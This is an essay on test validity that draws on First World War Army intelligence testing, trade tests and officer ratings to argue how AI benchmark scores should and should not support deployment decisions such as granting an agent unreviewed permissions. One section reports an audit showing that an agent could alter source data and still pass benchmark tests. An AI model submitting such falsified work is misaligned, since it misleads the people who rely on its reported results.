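In their 1957 book *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser judged a test by how much it improved an organization's decisions. They distinguished three kinds of decision. In selection, the organization accepts some people and rejects others. In placement, it keeps everyone but sorts them into levels, such as fast and slow training groups. In classification, it assigns people to jobs that call for different abilities. Van der Linden's *Applications of decision theory to test-based decision making* similarly defines classification as the case where each course of action has its own criterion. It adds a fourth kind of decision, mastery, which is deciding whether someone has learned enough.

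For selection, the main evidence is that people with higher scores do better later, but placement needs more than that. Cronbach and Gleser suggested that organizations could raise performance by fitting training to people's ability. Whitener (1988) points out in *The Utility of the Interaction of Aptitude with Instructional Support in Training* that this works only if ability and training interact. Suppose bright recruits learn faster than dull ones, but everyone learns a tenth faster in small classes. The test then predicts learning well, but it gives the Army no reason to put one group in small classes and the other in large ones.

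Classification is harder still, because one man's assignment affects everyone else's. Thorndike (1950), in *The Problem of Classification of Personnel*, illustrated this with three men, three jobs and a perfectly accurate measure of each man's aptitude for each job:

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Man 2 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Man 3 | 45 | 50 | 45 |

The highest total, 165, comes from putting Man 1 in Job C, Man 2 in Job A and Man 3 in Job B. Man 2 would do better in Job C than in Job A, but Man 1 would do better in Job C than Man 2 would. If Job B were important enough to count three times, Man 1 should go to Job B and Man 2 to Job C. A general rating would rank the men 1, 2, 3, but that ranking is no basis for choosing among the six possible assignments, whose totals range from 150 to 165.

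A little algebra explains why. Put the rating on a standard scale and call it *z*. If it correlates at *r*<sub>A</sub> with success in Job A and at *r*<sub>B</sub> with success in Job B, the best predictions of a man's success are *r*<sub>A</sub>*z* and *r*<sub>B</sub>*z*. The predicted difference between the jobs is

*(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>) × z*

If the rating predicts success in both jobs equally well, the difference in predicted success is zero for every man. In one of Thorndike's examples, one test correlates at 0.30 with success in each job and another at 0.40 with success in each, so together they cannot show which job suits whom. In another example, one test correlates at 0.30 with success in the first job only, and the other at 0.45 with success in the second job only. The difference in success predicted from these two tests correlates at 0.38 with the actual difference.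 Thorndike concluded that a test for classification should have almost no validity for some jobs. This is a problem for defenders of a single rating, whose main argument is that general ability helps in nearly every job.

Military psychologists did much of the later work on this problem. William Alley suggests that selection research would have advanced without them, but that classification research probably would not have. Even so, Johnson, Zeidner and Scholarios write in *Evaluating military selection and classification systems in the multiple job context* that designers still judge sets of tests such as the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery mainly by how much each test adds to prediction. The three researchers prefer a measure based on people's average predicted performance after they are assigned to jobs.

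### Messick, Kane and the professional Standards

The psychologist Samuel Messick gave the best-known version of the idea that validity belongs to interpretations rather than tests in 1989. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI benchmarks. Messick also wanted evaluators to consider the consequences of using a test.

A construct is the characteristic that a test is designed to measure, such as reasoning ability. A test can miss part of the construct, or its scores can depend on something else. How much either fault matters depends on how the scores will be used. Alpha does not measure leadership, which hardly matters for deciding who needs slower instruction but matters a great deal for choosing officers.

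Michael Kane turned these ideas into a two-step procedure. The evaluator first states the claim in full, including every inference from a person's answers to the decision and the assumptions behind each inference, and then tests those inferences. By Kane's standard, a vague claim fails before anyone collects data. "The rating aids assignment" is vague because it names neither the jobs nor what the Army would have done without the rating. Kane also compared the inferences to the spans of a bridge, which nobody can cross if one span fails, however strong the others are.

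The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* jointly with two other bodies, the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association. The 2014 edition is free to download from their *Open Access files*. Test makers cite the Standards in technical manuals, and they also appear in court cases and policy documents, according to *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards*.

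The Standards treat "the validity of the test" as an incorrect phrase unless the speaker specifies an interpretation and a use. Evidence that a mathematics test places students in the right course does not justify using it to promote them or to evaluate their teachers. Anyone who puts a score to a new use must supply evidence for that use. If a company gave a model access to its payroll because of a coding score from the model's developer, the company would have to show that the score supports that decision.

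The Standards describe a school district that keeps children with low test scores out of kindergarten. The scores may accurately predict which children will do well there. But if the district claims that its policy benefits the children most, it needs more evidence, because those with low scores might gain the most from attending. Similarly, a man's low grade on the Army tests might predict poor service without showing whether discharge, a labor unit or more training was the best response.

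Specialists disagree about how closely to tie interpretation to use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the Standards' definition because it makes the two a single idea. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, follow Kane in treating the decision as a further inference. They argue that a use needs more than a sound interpretation to justify it, and that a bad use does not refute the interpretation. Separating interpretation from use is more practical for the Army's ratings, because a critic could accept that Alpha measured reasoning fairly well and still reject it as grounds for discharge. But an organization that separates them may check only the interpretation, which is usually easier.

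### The seven purposes as seven claims

The table below applies Kane's method to Yerkes's seven purposes. Each row starts with the Army's decision, then gives the matching decision about an AI model.

| Decision | What must be true for the score to support it | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a man using his rating as well as his trade record. **AI:** choose a model's tasks | The rating improves on the trade record, and it helps to show which job suits him better | Later performance in several jobs, predicted with and without the rating; for models, results on several kinds of real task |
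| Build units of equal or suitable strength. **AI:** combine models in a team | A unit's performance depends on its members' ratings | Training progress of companies that officers built with and without ratings; for models, a similar comparison of teams |
| Examine men who respond badly to training or cause trouble. **AI:** restrict a model after complaints | The rating helps to separate low ability from illness, language difficulties or other causes | Agreement between ratings and causes that a separate examination finds; for models, causes found in records of the failures |
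| Train and place men in development battalions. **AI:** choose more training or trial work for a doubtful model | Men with different ratings do best with different training | Results for men with similar ratings whom the Army assigned at random to different courses; for models, a similar experiment |
| Choose men for officer training, promotion or special tasks. **AI:** release a model more widely or give it more permissions | The rating predicts performance at the higher level, where mistakes cost more | Later reports on officers by superiors who never saw the ratings; for models, error rates in a limited trial of the new permissions |
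| Find scouts, observers and other men of special skill. **AI:** give a specialized model its best work | The rating reflects that skill as well as general ability | Field trials that compare men with equal ratings; for models, trials on samples of the specialized work |
| Send low-scoring men to discharge, a development battalion, a labor unit or ordinary training. **AI:** withdraw a model or limit it to simple work | Men below the cut-off do better, or cost the Army less, under the chosen outcome than under the others | Records of similar low scorers under each outcome; for models, results when users keep them for limited work |

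The Army's best evidence, the agreement between test scores and officers' opinions of their men, does not fully support any of the seven decisions. It comes closest to supporting the fifth, but the officers were judging men in their existing positions, not after a promotion. Brigham's comparison of Alpha scores with success in officers' training camps is more relevant, though completing a camp is not the same as leading men in France. For development battalions, the Army would have needed to try different training on similar men, and correlations from ordinary service could not replace such a trial.

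### From benchmark items to a permission

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, move customer records between systems without a person reviewing each change (the fifth decision in the table). The agent has passed 22 of 25 benchmark tasks, or 88 percent. The score is invented, but the benchmark could be APEX-SWE, a set of software engineering tasks. Hua and colleagues audited the tests for all 25 public "Integration" tasks in APEX-SWE.

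The company must first infer from the marks that the agent did the work correctly. In one APEX-SWE task, the agent has to write a script that uploads a file of user records. Six tests check things like whether the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals, so an agent could upload invented records and pass. Hua and colleagues found that in 13 of the 25 tasks an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. An agent that passed 22 tasks must have passed at least 10 of those 13, so at least 10 of its passes are weak evidence that it kept the data intact.

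The next inference is from the agent's result on these 25 tasks to its success rate on similar ones. If the tasks were a random sample and the marking were perfect, the result would be reasonably consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 70 to 96 percent. The tasks are also public, and if the developer trained the agent on them, its score could be much higher than its success rate on new tasks.

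The company must then infer how the agent will perform on the company's own systems. In the upload task, the benchmark supplies a prepared file, login details and a local stand-in for a cloud service, and the task ends before deployment. Real customer records may contain duplicates or conflicting entries, and other people may change them while the agent is working. A good benchmark score could therefore overstate how well the agent would perform at the company. A trial on copies of the company's records would be better evidence.

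Finally, the company has to decide whether the agent's expected performance justifies the permission. Suppose that a review costs $20 and catches every error, and that an undetected error costs $2,000. Skipping the review saves money only if the agent makes errors in fewer than 1 percent of changes. Even if the agent made no errors on 25 randomly chosen tasks, its error rate could plausibly be as high as about 11 percent. The company would need about 300 such tasks without an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 percent. It would also have to check whether errors mainly affected one group of customers, such as those with unusual names.

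The same score might be enough to let the agent draft changes for a person to review. Errors would still waste time, but the reviewer could stop them from reaching customers.

### Validity theory in recent AI research

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer the fullest adaptation of Kane's method to benchmarks. They ask researchers to define an inference, specify the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to fit the evidence. They apply the method to two cases, using other researchers' published results.

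The first is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models identify the objects in photographs. When researchers built another version from new images, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse but ranked in the same order. A user could therefore rely on ImageNet to choose the better of two models, but not to confirm that a model met a minimum accuracy.

In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict outcomes such as school grades and material hardship for 15-year-olds. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. In repeated random samples of the test data, the top model for predicting grades changed more than half the time. The results are good evidence that all the models predicted poorly, but weak evidence about which was best.

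Together these cases support validity theory's central claim that the same scores can be sound for one use and unsound for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a decision rule to reflect the costs and benefits, treat relevant groups fairly and avoid harmful wider effects. Neither case follows a decision through to its results, so these requirements are argued for but not tested here.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examines tests of AI agents, which often involve computer-written tasks, simulated users and automated judges. He proposes that the validity of the whole process is at most the product of the validity of these three stages:

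*V<sub>total</sub> ≤ V<sub>1</sub> × V<sub>2</sub> × V<sub>3</sub>*

If the stages preserve 70, 80 and 75 percent of the useful signal, the final score preserves no more than 42 percent. Caban calls the formula a heuristic rather than a theorem, and he could not measure the third stage for any benchmark he examined, so the 42 percent only illustrates how errors can build up.

His survey is firmer evidence. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation it covers, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between judges. He chose the papers to cover particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. He also cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of a benchmark's airline booking tasks. A fault like that would undermine every decision based on the score.

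The audit by Hua and colleagues is the most direct demonstration that work can pass a benchmark's tests and still be wrong. For the file-upload task, they wrote three scripts that altered the data, and all three passed the original tests. One additional check caught them all. The audit does not show how often real agents submit such work. Hua and colleagues also propose that every benchmark report the activity it represents, the test conditions, the work product required and the part of that product the score checks. No one has yet tested whether such reports would lead to better decisions.

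Researchers can find many of these problems only by looking at individual questions and answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 benchmark questions. The collection shows that such data can be shared on a large scale, and the paper's analyses of it found poor questions and mismatches between a benchmark's stated purpose and its content. The paper also recommends that evaluators release these data by default. A buyer could use item-level data to check whether two models with the same score had failed on the same questions, but the data would not show how either model would perform in the buyer's own work.

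### The cost of validating every use

A developer with ten models and seven decisions would need seventy studies if it validated every use of every model separately. Many would be small, and small studies can mislead, as Schmidt and Hunter argued about employment tests. By the time the studies were finished, the developer might have replaced the models. The Army faced a similar time limit, since even an excellent study of officer selection would have been of little use if it was finished after the armistice.

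Supporters of separate evidence reply that most of the work does not have to be repeated. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide claims into common inferences partly so that researchers can apply the same conditions in many settings. For example, all seven Army purposes depended on accurate marking, so one check of the marking would have been enough for all of them. The Army could also have used one test for all seven purposes and recorded what happened to the men afterward. Clerks could have followed the men from the 1917 trial through training, promotion and discharge while testing continued elsewhere, and the Army would have had some results by the summer of 1918.

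The Standards also let evaluators rely on pooled studies from other settings when these are numerous, consistent and similar to the new situation. A small local study may then add little or even mislead. The Standards also allow the amount of evidence to vary with the stakes and validation to end with a provisional judgment. Caban similarly varies the agreement he would require between judges according to the stakes, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. He would accept 0.67 for exploratory work but require 0.80 when a score decides deployment.

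Another reply to the objection is that a broader claim needs more evidence because it depends on more conditions. It takes fairly little work to test whether one model corrects Python programs better than another. The claim that a rating is good enough for every decision would take the most work to test, and it seems easy to establish only when nobody tests it.

Some of the checking is also getting faster. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a search tool that takes a description of an intended use and finds relevant questions in more than 20 collections of benchmarks in about five seconds. When they changed a query from programming in Python to programming in Go, a less common language, the number of relevant questions fell sharply. A company choosing a model for Go could learn from this that a general programming score was weak evidence for its purpose. Item-level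 data can also take little extra work to collect, because every benchmark run already produces them.

These replies answer much of the objection for the early inferences, but less for the last one. A search tool can show that a benchmark has few questions about Go, but not whether a model will write reliable Go programs for a particular company. Finding that out takes a trial in real work, and rare, serious failures may take months to appear. A company that cannot wait may have to rely on results from an earlier version of the model, and it would need evidence that the new version behaves similarly.

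## The case for a first screen followed by other evidence

An organization with too many candidates to try each one in real work can use a cheap general rating to choose which ones to try. Suppose a company is considering sixty AI models, a rating costs $10 per model and a proper trial costs $1,000. Trying every model would cost $60,000. Rating all sixty and trying the six with the highest ratings would cost $6,600.

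Supporters of this middle position would let the Army use a man's letter grade to begin an inquiry about him for any of the seven purposes, but would require other evidence before it made a decision. The Army's examiners already planned to do this with low scorers, whom they would test individually before recommending discharge.

Intelligence testing began as a first screen. Zeidner and Drucker (1988), in *Behavioral Science in the Army*, describe how the French psychologist Alfred Binet built his scale to find schoolchildren who needed special education. Binet used a single score for that purpose and did not intend a low score to mark a child as permanently incapable.

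Yoakum and Yerkes, who wrote the Army's handbook, also acknowledged limits to the test grades. Zeidner and Drucker, citing a later critic of the tests, report that the two psychologists conceded that Alpha and Beta "do not measure loyalty, bravery, power to command" or the emotional traits that keep a man going. But they added that such qualities were "far more likely to be found in men of superior intelligence", so an officer who believed them could still take an A as a sign of courage.

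Yerkes was more careful in his 1919 paper for engineers. He wrote that the tests were "to aid" in each decision, and that superior intelligence "suggests" considering a man for advancement.

### Scott's committee and the qualification card

The Army had a rival personnel system that relied much less on intelligence. On August 5, 1917, the Secretary of War created the Committee on Classification of Personnel in the Army. Its director, the psychologist Walter Dill Scott, had developed tests for choosing salesmen before the war. Yerkes and Terman, who were leaders of the testing program, also sat on Scott's committee.

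Yerkes's 1919 report included a summary of this work by Walter Bingham, the committee's secretary. The committee began with $25,000 and eventually received $851,650. About 450 officers and 7,000 enlisted men worked in its personnel offices. They interviewed and classified roughly three and a half million soldiers, about twice as many as the psychologists tested.

Interviewers recorded each man's schooling, occupation and military experience on a qualification card. The committee also defined hundreds of trades and listed the skilled workers that each kind of platoon, company and regiment needed. A clearing office in Washington then divided the Army's requests for specialists among the camps according to which skilled men each camp had. By the armistice it had filled requests for about 600,000 men.

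For skilled work, the first screen was a man's own account of his trade. A personnel officer who needed carpenters could start with the men whose cards listed carpentry, then use their intelligence grades as additional information.

That account was often wrong. Chapman (1921), in *Trade Tests*, explains that some recruits claimed skills they did not have, while others honestly overestimated or underestimated themselves. The Army sent men to France based on their cards, and some failed at the trades they had claimed. Interviewers also differed in whether they accepted a man who knew a little about a trade or insisted on familiarity with every branch of it.

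### Trade tests as a second stage

The committee developed trade tests to check these claims. The Army needed men in about 400 occupations and could not keep an expert in each one at every camp, so an examiner who did not know the trade had to be able to give the test. The result had to be independent of his opinion, and most of the tests had to be quick and require no tools.

Trade tests were of four kinds: oral questions, questions using pictures, practical tasks and written tests for groups. In an oral test, the examiner might ask an automobile mechanic what material the float in a carburetor was made of. The question measures knowledge rather than skill, so it works only if most mechanics learn such facts by repairing cars.

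Most of the experienced industrial men the developers consulted rejected this assumption. They said they knew good workmen who could not answer a single question about their trade. Chapman, who had worked on the tests, replied that only a trial could settle the matter. A usable test had to separate novices, apprentices, ordinary skilled workers and experts. By the armistice, examiners had tested about 130,000 men who claimed a trade.

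Chapman also argued that the care a test needs depends on the decision that follows it. A factory could put a doubtful machinist to work and soon find out whether he could do the job, but the Army might not discover its mistake until the man was in France.

### The officer rating scale

For officers, Scott's committee used a rating by a superior. Cobb and Yerkes (1921), in *Intellectual and Educational Status of the Medical Profession*, give the scale's five qualities and the maximum points for each:

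| Quality | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Physical qualities | 15 |
| Intelligence | 15 |
| Leadership | 15 |
| Personal qualities | 15 |
| General value to the service | 40 |
| Total | 100 |

Intelligence counted for at most 15 points, but its real influence was probably larger, because a superior who thought a man clever may also have given him more of the 40 points for general value. Unlike Alpha, the scale included leadership, and the rater had usually seen the officer at work.

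The Army first used Scott's scale to help choose candidates for commissions. By the end of the war, superiors were rating every officer every three months, and the Army used the ratings to help decide promotions, demotions and discharges. Scott's system therefore also used one composite number for very different decisions.

The number was not very reliable. Cobb and Yerkes print the record of a lieutenant colonel in the Medical Corps who received 97 points on his first rating, 78 on his second and 75 on his third. They had planned to measure this kind of inconsistency across their whole group of medical officers. Then they saw H. O. Rugg's unpublished report on the scale and left the ratings out of their analysis.

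Rugg found that two successive ratings by the same superior differed by nine points on average. When different superiors gave the ratings, the average difference ranged from nine to seventeen points. If these differences were random errors with a normal distribution, a single rating was typically off by about eight points in the first case and by up to fifteen in the second. Some officers must have improved or declined in three months, so these figures probably overstate the error. Even so, Rugg thought it very unlikely that one rating would place an officer in the correct fifth of the scale.

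Averaging several superiors' ratings would have reduced random error, but not any prejudice they shared. An organization that follows a first screen with other evidence has to check that evidence too, because an unreliable second stage can reverse a correct result from the first.

The Army nevertheless preferred Scott's work. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War*, the Army ended Yerkes's testing program soon after the war but judged Scott's committee a great success and awarded Scott the Distinguished Service Medal. This shows that the Army found his system useful, not that the officer ratings were accurate.

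### What line officers thought of the tests

Yerkes reported that after the 1917 trial of the intelligence tests in four camps, about 75 percent of the regimental and company commanders who knew something of the ratings favored the testing and wanted it extended. He added that this proportion tended to rise as officers learned more about the testing.

The figure excludes commanders who knew nothing of the ratings. Those who wanted the tests to continue did not necessarily think a grade should settle a man's future. A captain could welcome the grades as a quick first impression of two hundred strangers and still judge each man himself.

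Reactions varied a good deal from camp to camp. Zeidner and Drucker quote an account of "outright hostility" in some camps, while other camps gave the examiners suitable facilities and then ignored them. In April 1918 an Army post newspaper printed an anonymous poem mocking the psychologists, reproduced in History Matters' *The March of the Psychos*.

Officials also scrutinized the program repeatedly. Yerkes records that a committee of the War College Division, part of the Army's General Staff, inquired into the value of the tests before the Secretary of War extended them in January 1918. Zeidner and Drucker count three formal investigations that challenged the value of the psychologists' work, and say some officials had become suspicious of Yerkes's intentions. Yerkes thought the Army made too little use of the tests.

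Part of the resistance probably came from a preference for judging men by trial in service. Cobb and Yerkes report that in most branches, officer candidates went through hard training and regular examinations. Instructors judged them mainly on how well they learned and adapted, and could recommend them for a commission. Scott's scale fitted this practice because a superior gave the points, but the letter grade came from psychologists outside the chain of command, who worked under the Surgeon General and had seen a man for about an hour.

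Colonel Henry Shaw of the Medical Corps, though sympathetic to the tests, distinguished intelligence from usefulness when he reported on the testing at Camp Lee, Virginia, in November 1917. There, 66 percent of engineer officers received an A, compared with 27 percent of medical officers. Shaw thought the tests had put the branches in roughly the right order of "mentality", but said he was in no position to judge their comparative efficiency.

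### Compensatory and multiple-hurdle rules

Anyone who collects several kinds of evidence has to decide how to combine them. Cobb and Yerkes describe a 51-year-old medical captain who scored 19 on Alpha, a grade of D. His result on the Army's professional examination was "Qualified", but a superior gave him less than half the possible points on Scott's scale. Whether he should have stayed in his post depends on how much weight each result deserves.

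Under a compensatory rule like Alpha's, the evaluator compares a total or average with one cut-off. Under a multiple-hurdle rule, the evaluator sets a minimum for each measure, and a candidate must meet all of them. The two rules can give opposite results for the same candidates. In this invented example, the two measures of an AI model have equal weight in the average:

| Model | Capability | Reliability | Average | Rule: average of at least 65 | Rule: at least 60 on each |
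|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95 | 40 | 67.5 | Pass | Fail |
| Y | 64 | 64 | 64 | Fail | Pass |

With the averaging rule, each extra point of capability makes up for one lost point of reliability. Model X would still pass if its reliability fell to 35. That may be acceptable for a model that suggests advertising slogans, but not for one that sends payments.

Scott's scale was compensatory. An officer with only 6 points for leadership and full marks for everything else would have scored 91. If the Army considered leadership indispensable, it could have set a separate minimum for it, as some AI developers set separate thresholds for particular dangers.

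But hurdles are more sensitive to measurement error than averages are. Suppose a model's true level is 62 on both measures, and each test has a typical random error of five points. If the rule requires at least 60 on each test, the model should pass, but it will do so only about 43 percent of the time. If the rule requires an average of 60 instead, the model will pass about 71 percent of the time, because errors on the two tests partly cancel. Each extra hurdle rejects more candidates who should pass. It therefore makes sense to use hurdles only for qualities the job requires, and to let strong scores on other measures offset weak ones.

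An organization also has to decide where to set each minimum score, and it may choose a number for convenience. In the Second World War, the Army required officer candidates to score at least 110 on its new General Classification Test, on which the average was 100. Coumbe, Condly and Skimmyhorn, in *Still Soldiers and Scholars*, found that the Army had no objective reason for choosing 110, but that the number allowed it to fill its places.

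An organization that is short of people can also waive its minimum. Coumbe and colleagues report that during the Vietnam War, the Army granted hundreds of waivers from the entrance tests for its college officer-training program. A developer under pressure to release a model could make similar exceptions. A published minimum is therefore weak evidence about the candidates who were accepted unless the organization also publishes its exceptions.

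### Candidates who never get a second look

A first screen saves money because nobody examines the rejected candidates any further. This is also its main weakness, because good candidates who are rejected get no second chance. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recruits would make good officers, and that a screen passes 300 recruits, including 70 of the 100. The screen is useful, since choosing 300 recruits at random would yield only about 30 good officers. But even a perfect training camp could not find more than 70, because the other 30 never go to the camp.

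The camp's own records would not show the loss, because they cover only the men who passed. To estimate it, the Army could have sent a random sample of the low-graded men to the camp. The sample would have had to be large, because 70 men drawn from the 700 in this example would include only about three good officers.

A single screen can also affect some groups much more than others. In Cobb and Yerkes's figures for the whole Army, 83 percent of engineer officers had an A, compared with about 44 percent of medical officers and 22 percent of veterinary officers. If the Army had considered only A men for commissions, it would have excluded more than half of its medical officers, regardless of how well they treated patients.

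The same problem arises when a company uses a composite rating to shortlist AI models. If a general factor explains 75 percent of the variance in scores, a model that leads another by half a standard deviation on that factor will still do worse on a particular test about one time in four. A company looking for the best model for one kind of work should therefore drop only the models that are far behind, and should also try any lower-ranked model known to be good at that work.

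Busy users may also stop after the first stage. The psychologists tested recruits during their first two weeks in camp, while the men were in quarantine, so the personnel officer had a letter grade for each man before any officer had seen him work. Later evidence took time to collect, and Brigham's account of the missed individual examinations shows that camps in a hurry could leave it out.

Even people who understood the tests well could come to treat the score as the most important fact about a person. Terman had served on both Scott's committee and Yerkes's, and History Matters quotes him as saying in 1922, "There is nothing about an individual as important as his IQ."

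A written warning that a score is only an aid is a weak safeguard. A stronger one is to require a second, independent piece of evidence before anyone can act on the score. The Army could also have withheld each man's grade until his officer had recorded an opinion of him. The officer would then have had to assess the man without knowing his grade, which would have made the opinion an independent check on the test.

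## Assignment: does one score show where a soldier or a model belongs?

An Army personnel officer has two recruits and two openings, one for a clerk and one for a mechanic. One recruit scores 80 on a clerical test and 40 on a mechanical test. The other scores 40 and 80. Both average 60, so a single rating gives the officer no reason to prefer either man for either job. If the scores measure how well each man would do in each job, giving each man the job he scored higher on yields 80 + 80 = 160 points, and swapping them yields 40 + 40 = 80. An officer who knew only the single ratings and tossed a coin would get 120 on average.

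The averages in this invented example are perfectly accurate, but they leave out the difference between each man's two scores, and this decision depends only on that difference.

Some openings called for several qualities in one man. A regimental sergeant major ran the clerical work of a regiment's headquarters, so he had to know Army paperwork and have some authority over other soldiers. A high Alpha score might suggest that a man would learn the paperwork quickly, but a personnel officer would probably find a candidate sooner by pulling the qualification cards that listed office work and military experience and asking those men's commanders about them.

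### When one score is enough

One score helps with assignment when ability matters more in some jobs than in others. Suppose a man of average ability would have a performance rating of 60 points as either a signaller or a driver. Each standard deviation of ability adds 20 points in signalling but only 5 in driving. One recruit is a standard deviation above average and another is a standard deviation below.

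| Assignment | Abler man | Less able man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler man signals, less able man drives | 80 | 55 | 135 |
| Abler man drives, less able man signals | 65 | 40 | 105 |

An officer who assigned the jobs by coin toss would average 120 points, so using the rating adds 15 points. If ability had added 10 points in both jobs, the total would have been 120 under either assignment.

Such differences exist: Schmidt and Hunter found that mental ability predicted performance much better in professional and managerial jobs than in unskilled ones. An officer who sends his ablest men to the more complex jobs is therefore using a single rating sensibly, if he can compare performance across jobs. Thorndike wanted predictions for different jobs put into common units that reflect both the validity of the tests and the importance of each job. No test can determine a job's importance, so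 someone in the Army has to decide how much a good signaller is worth compared with a good driver.

### Balancing companies

The camps' personnel adjutants assigned recruits and used the ratings to build units. According to Yerkes, they followed a unit's intelligence specification if it had one. Otherwise they gave the companies of a regiment about the same mental strength, to avoid "weak links in the army chain".

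A general rating suits this purpose better than most, because the adjutant wants to equalize a general level and does not need to know who should be the clerk. But he could have achieved much of the balance without a test by assigning men at random. An infantry company had about 250 men. If Alpha scores had a standard deviation of about 40 points, as the letter grades roughly imply, a randomly assigned company's average would typically have differed from the camp's by only about 2.5 points.

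The number of very able men would have varied more between companies. About 13 percent of all men were rated A or B, so a company filled at random would have had about 32 of them on average, and about 95 percent of companies would have had between 22 and 43. An unlucky company could therefore have had half as many as a lucky one, and an adjutant with the ratings could have evened this out.

Camps did not fill companies at random, however. Men from the same district often arrived together, and some units took most of the men with a particular trade. The ratings were probably most useful for correcting the resulting imbalances. The commanders' approval does not show whether evenly matched companies trained faster or fought better.

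An adjutant also had to decide which measure to equalize across companies. A company where every man scored 60 would have the same average as one where half scored 110 and half scored 10, but the second would have many more candidates for sergeant and many more men who struggled with instructions. The adjutant already had the men's letter grades and could avoid this problem by giving each company the same number of men with each grade.

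### Occupational scores

The War Department also compared the scores of men in different occupations. Echterbecker (1919), in *The Dartmouth S. A. T. C. and the Army Intelligence Tests*, used the department's figures to compare student soldiers at Dartmouth College with 75 other groups. For each of the highest-scoring groups, a chart showed the median and a bar covering the middle half of the scores.

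Engineer officers came first, and Army chaplains were the only other occupational group with a median in the A range. The top twelve also included medical officers, civil engineers, accountants, stenographers, bookkeepers and mechanical engineers. If the chart lists these groups in order of their medians, as its first few places suggest, stenographers and bookkeepers ranked above mechanical engineers, but their higher medians would not have made them better suited to designing machines.

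With 75 groups on a 212-point scale, the bars had to overlap heavily. Each bar also covered only the middle half of its group, so a great many men outscored the typical member of a higher-ranked occupation.

The students' results show that an adjutant could not tell from such a table which job a man was prepared for. Of the 595 men tested at Dartmouth, 420, or 71 percent, received an A. Among groups of trained officers in service, only the engineers did better, with 79 percent. Field artillery officers did worse than the students, but this did not mean that the students were better prepared to direct a battery's fire.

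The table is even less reliable for inferring an occupation from a score. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 recruits are civil engineers and 20 of those engineers have an A. About 450 recruits will have an A, so an adjutant who looked for engineers among them would find one in every 22 or so and miss the other 30. If the qualification cards were accurate, he could find all 50 by looking under "civil engineer".

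The rating was more useful for army jobs with no civilian equivalent. A cook's card showed where he would be useful, but few recruits had ever fired a machine gun. For such jobs, an adjutant might reasonably have used the rating to find men who would learn quickly.

Scores on the separate parts of the test might have helped too. Cobb and Yerkes observed that groups of officers with similar overall standing could have extremely different profiles across the tests. Clerks marked each part of Alpha before totaling them, so the camps already had eight scores for every man who took it. To learn which scores mattered for which job, the camps would have needed records of how the men later performed.

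### Men of special skill

The 1920 handbook listed finding scouts and observers among the purposes of the rating, but the psychologists did not rely on the Alpha test for this. Yerkes records that John B. Watson and Madison Bentley worked for the Division of Military Intelligence on separate methods of selecting and training these men. One subcommittee, under Edward Thorndike, dealt with selection for tasks requiring special aptitude, and another covered aviation, including the examination of recruits.

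The chief psychological examiner at Camp Lee was equally modest about the group tests, which he said were not meant to distinguish an aviator from an artilleryman, or a signal officer from a man who dug trenches. He thought they quickly identified men of low attainment and gave the Army a basis for promotions and for assignments that demanded more than average intelligence. Those uses are close to the case where one score works, because ability matters more in some jobs than in others.

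### How much an organization can gain from classification

Hubert Brogden, a psychologist in the Army's Adjutant General's Office, worked out what an organization gains by assigning people using separate predictions for each job. In *An Approach to the Problem of Differential Prediction*, Brogden (1946) considered how to fill several kinds of position from one group of applicants. In his procedure, each job has its own weighted sum of the test scores, and the organization accepts a person for a job only if his sum reaches that job's minimum.

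Brogden's *Efficiency of Classification as a Function of Number of Jobs* (1959) related the gain to the number of jobs, the percentage of applicants rejected, the validity of the predictions and the correlation between them. In the simplest case, an organization rejects nobody and needs equal numbers of people in each job, and the gain can be derived in a few steps.

1. Measure performance in every job on a standard scale. Assume that the tests predict each job with the same validity, *R*, and that the predictions for any two jobs correlate at *r*.
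2. Each prediction can then be written as *R × (√r × G + √(1 − r) × S)*. *G* is the person's general level, which is the same for all jobs, and *S* is his specific aptitude for one job. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they are unrelated.
3. Since *G* is the same whichever job a person gets, his best job is the one with his highest *S*.
4. Call the average of a person's highest *S* value *k*. If aptitudes are normally distributed, *k* is 0.56 for two jobs, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.
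5. *G* averages zero across the whole group. The average gain over random assignment is therefore

*gain = R × √(1 − r) × k*

With a validity of 0.5, the formula gives these gains in standard deviations of performance:

| Correlation between predictions | 2 jobs | 5 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

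The bottom row represents the Army's letter grade. If an officer predicts performance in every job from the same rating, the predictions correlate perfectly and he gains nothing by using them to assign men, no matter how many jobs he has to fill.

The row above it is more surprising, because assignment to ten jobs still gains 0.24 standard deviations when the predictions correlate at 0.9. A supporter of one rating might well call predictions that similar the same thing. The gain depends on the square root of 1 − *r*, which is 0.32 when *r* is 0.9. An employer who used a single test of the same validity and hired only the better half of its applicants would gain 0.40, but the organization in the table turns no one away.

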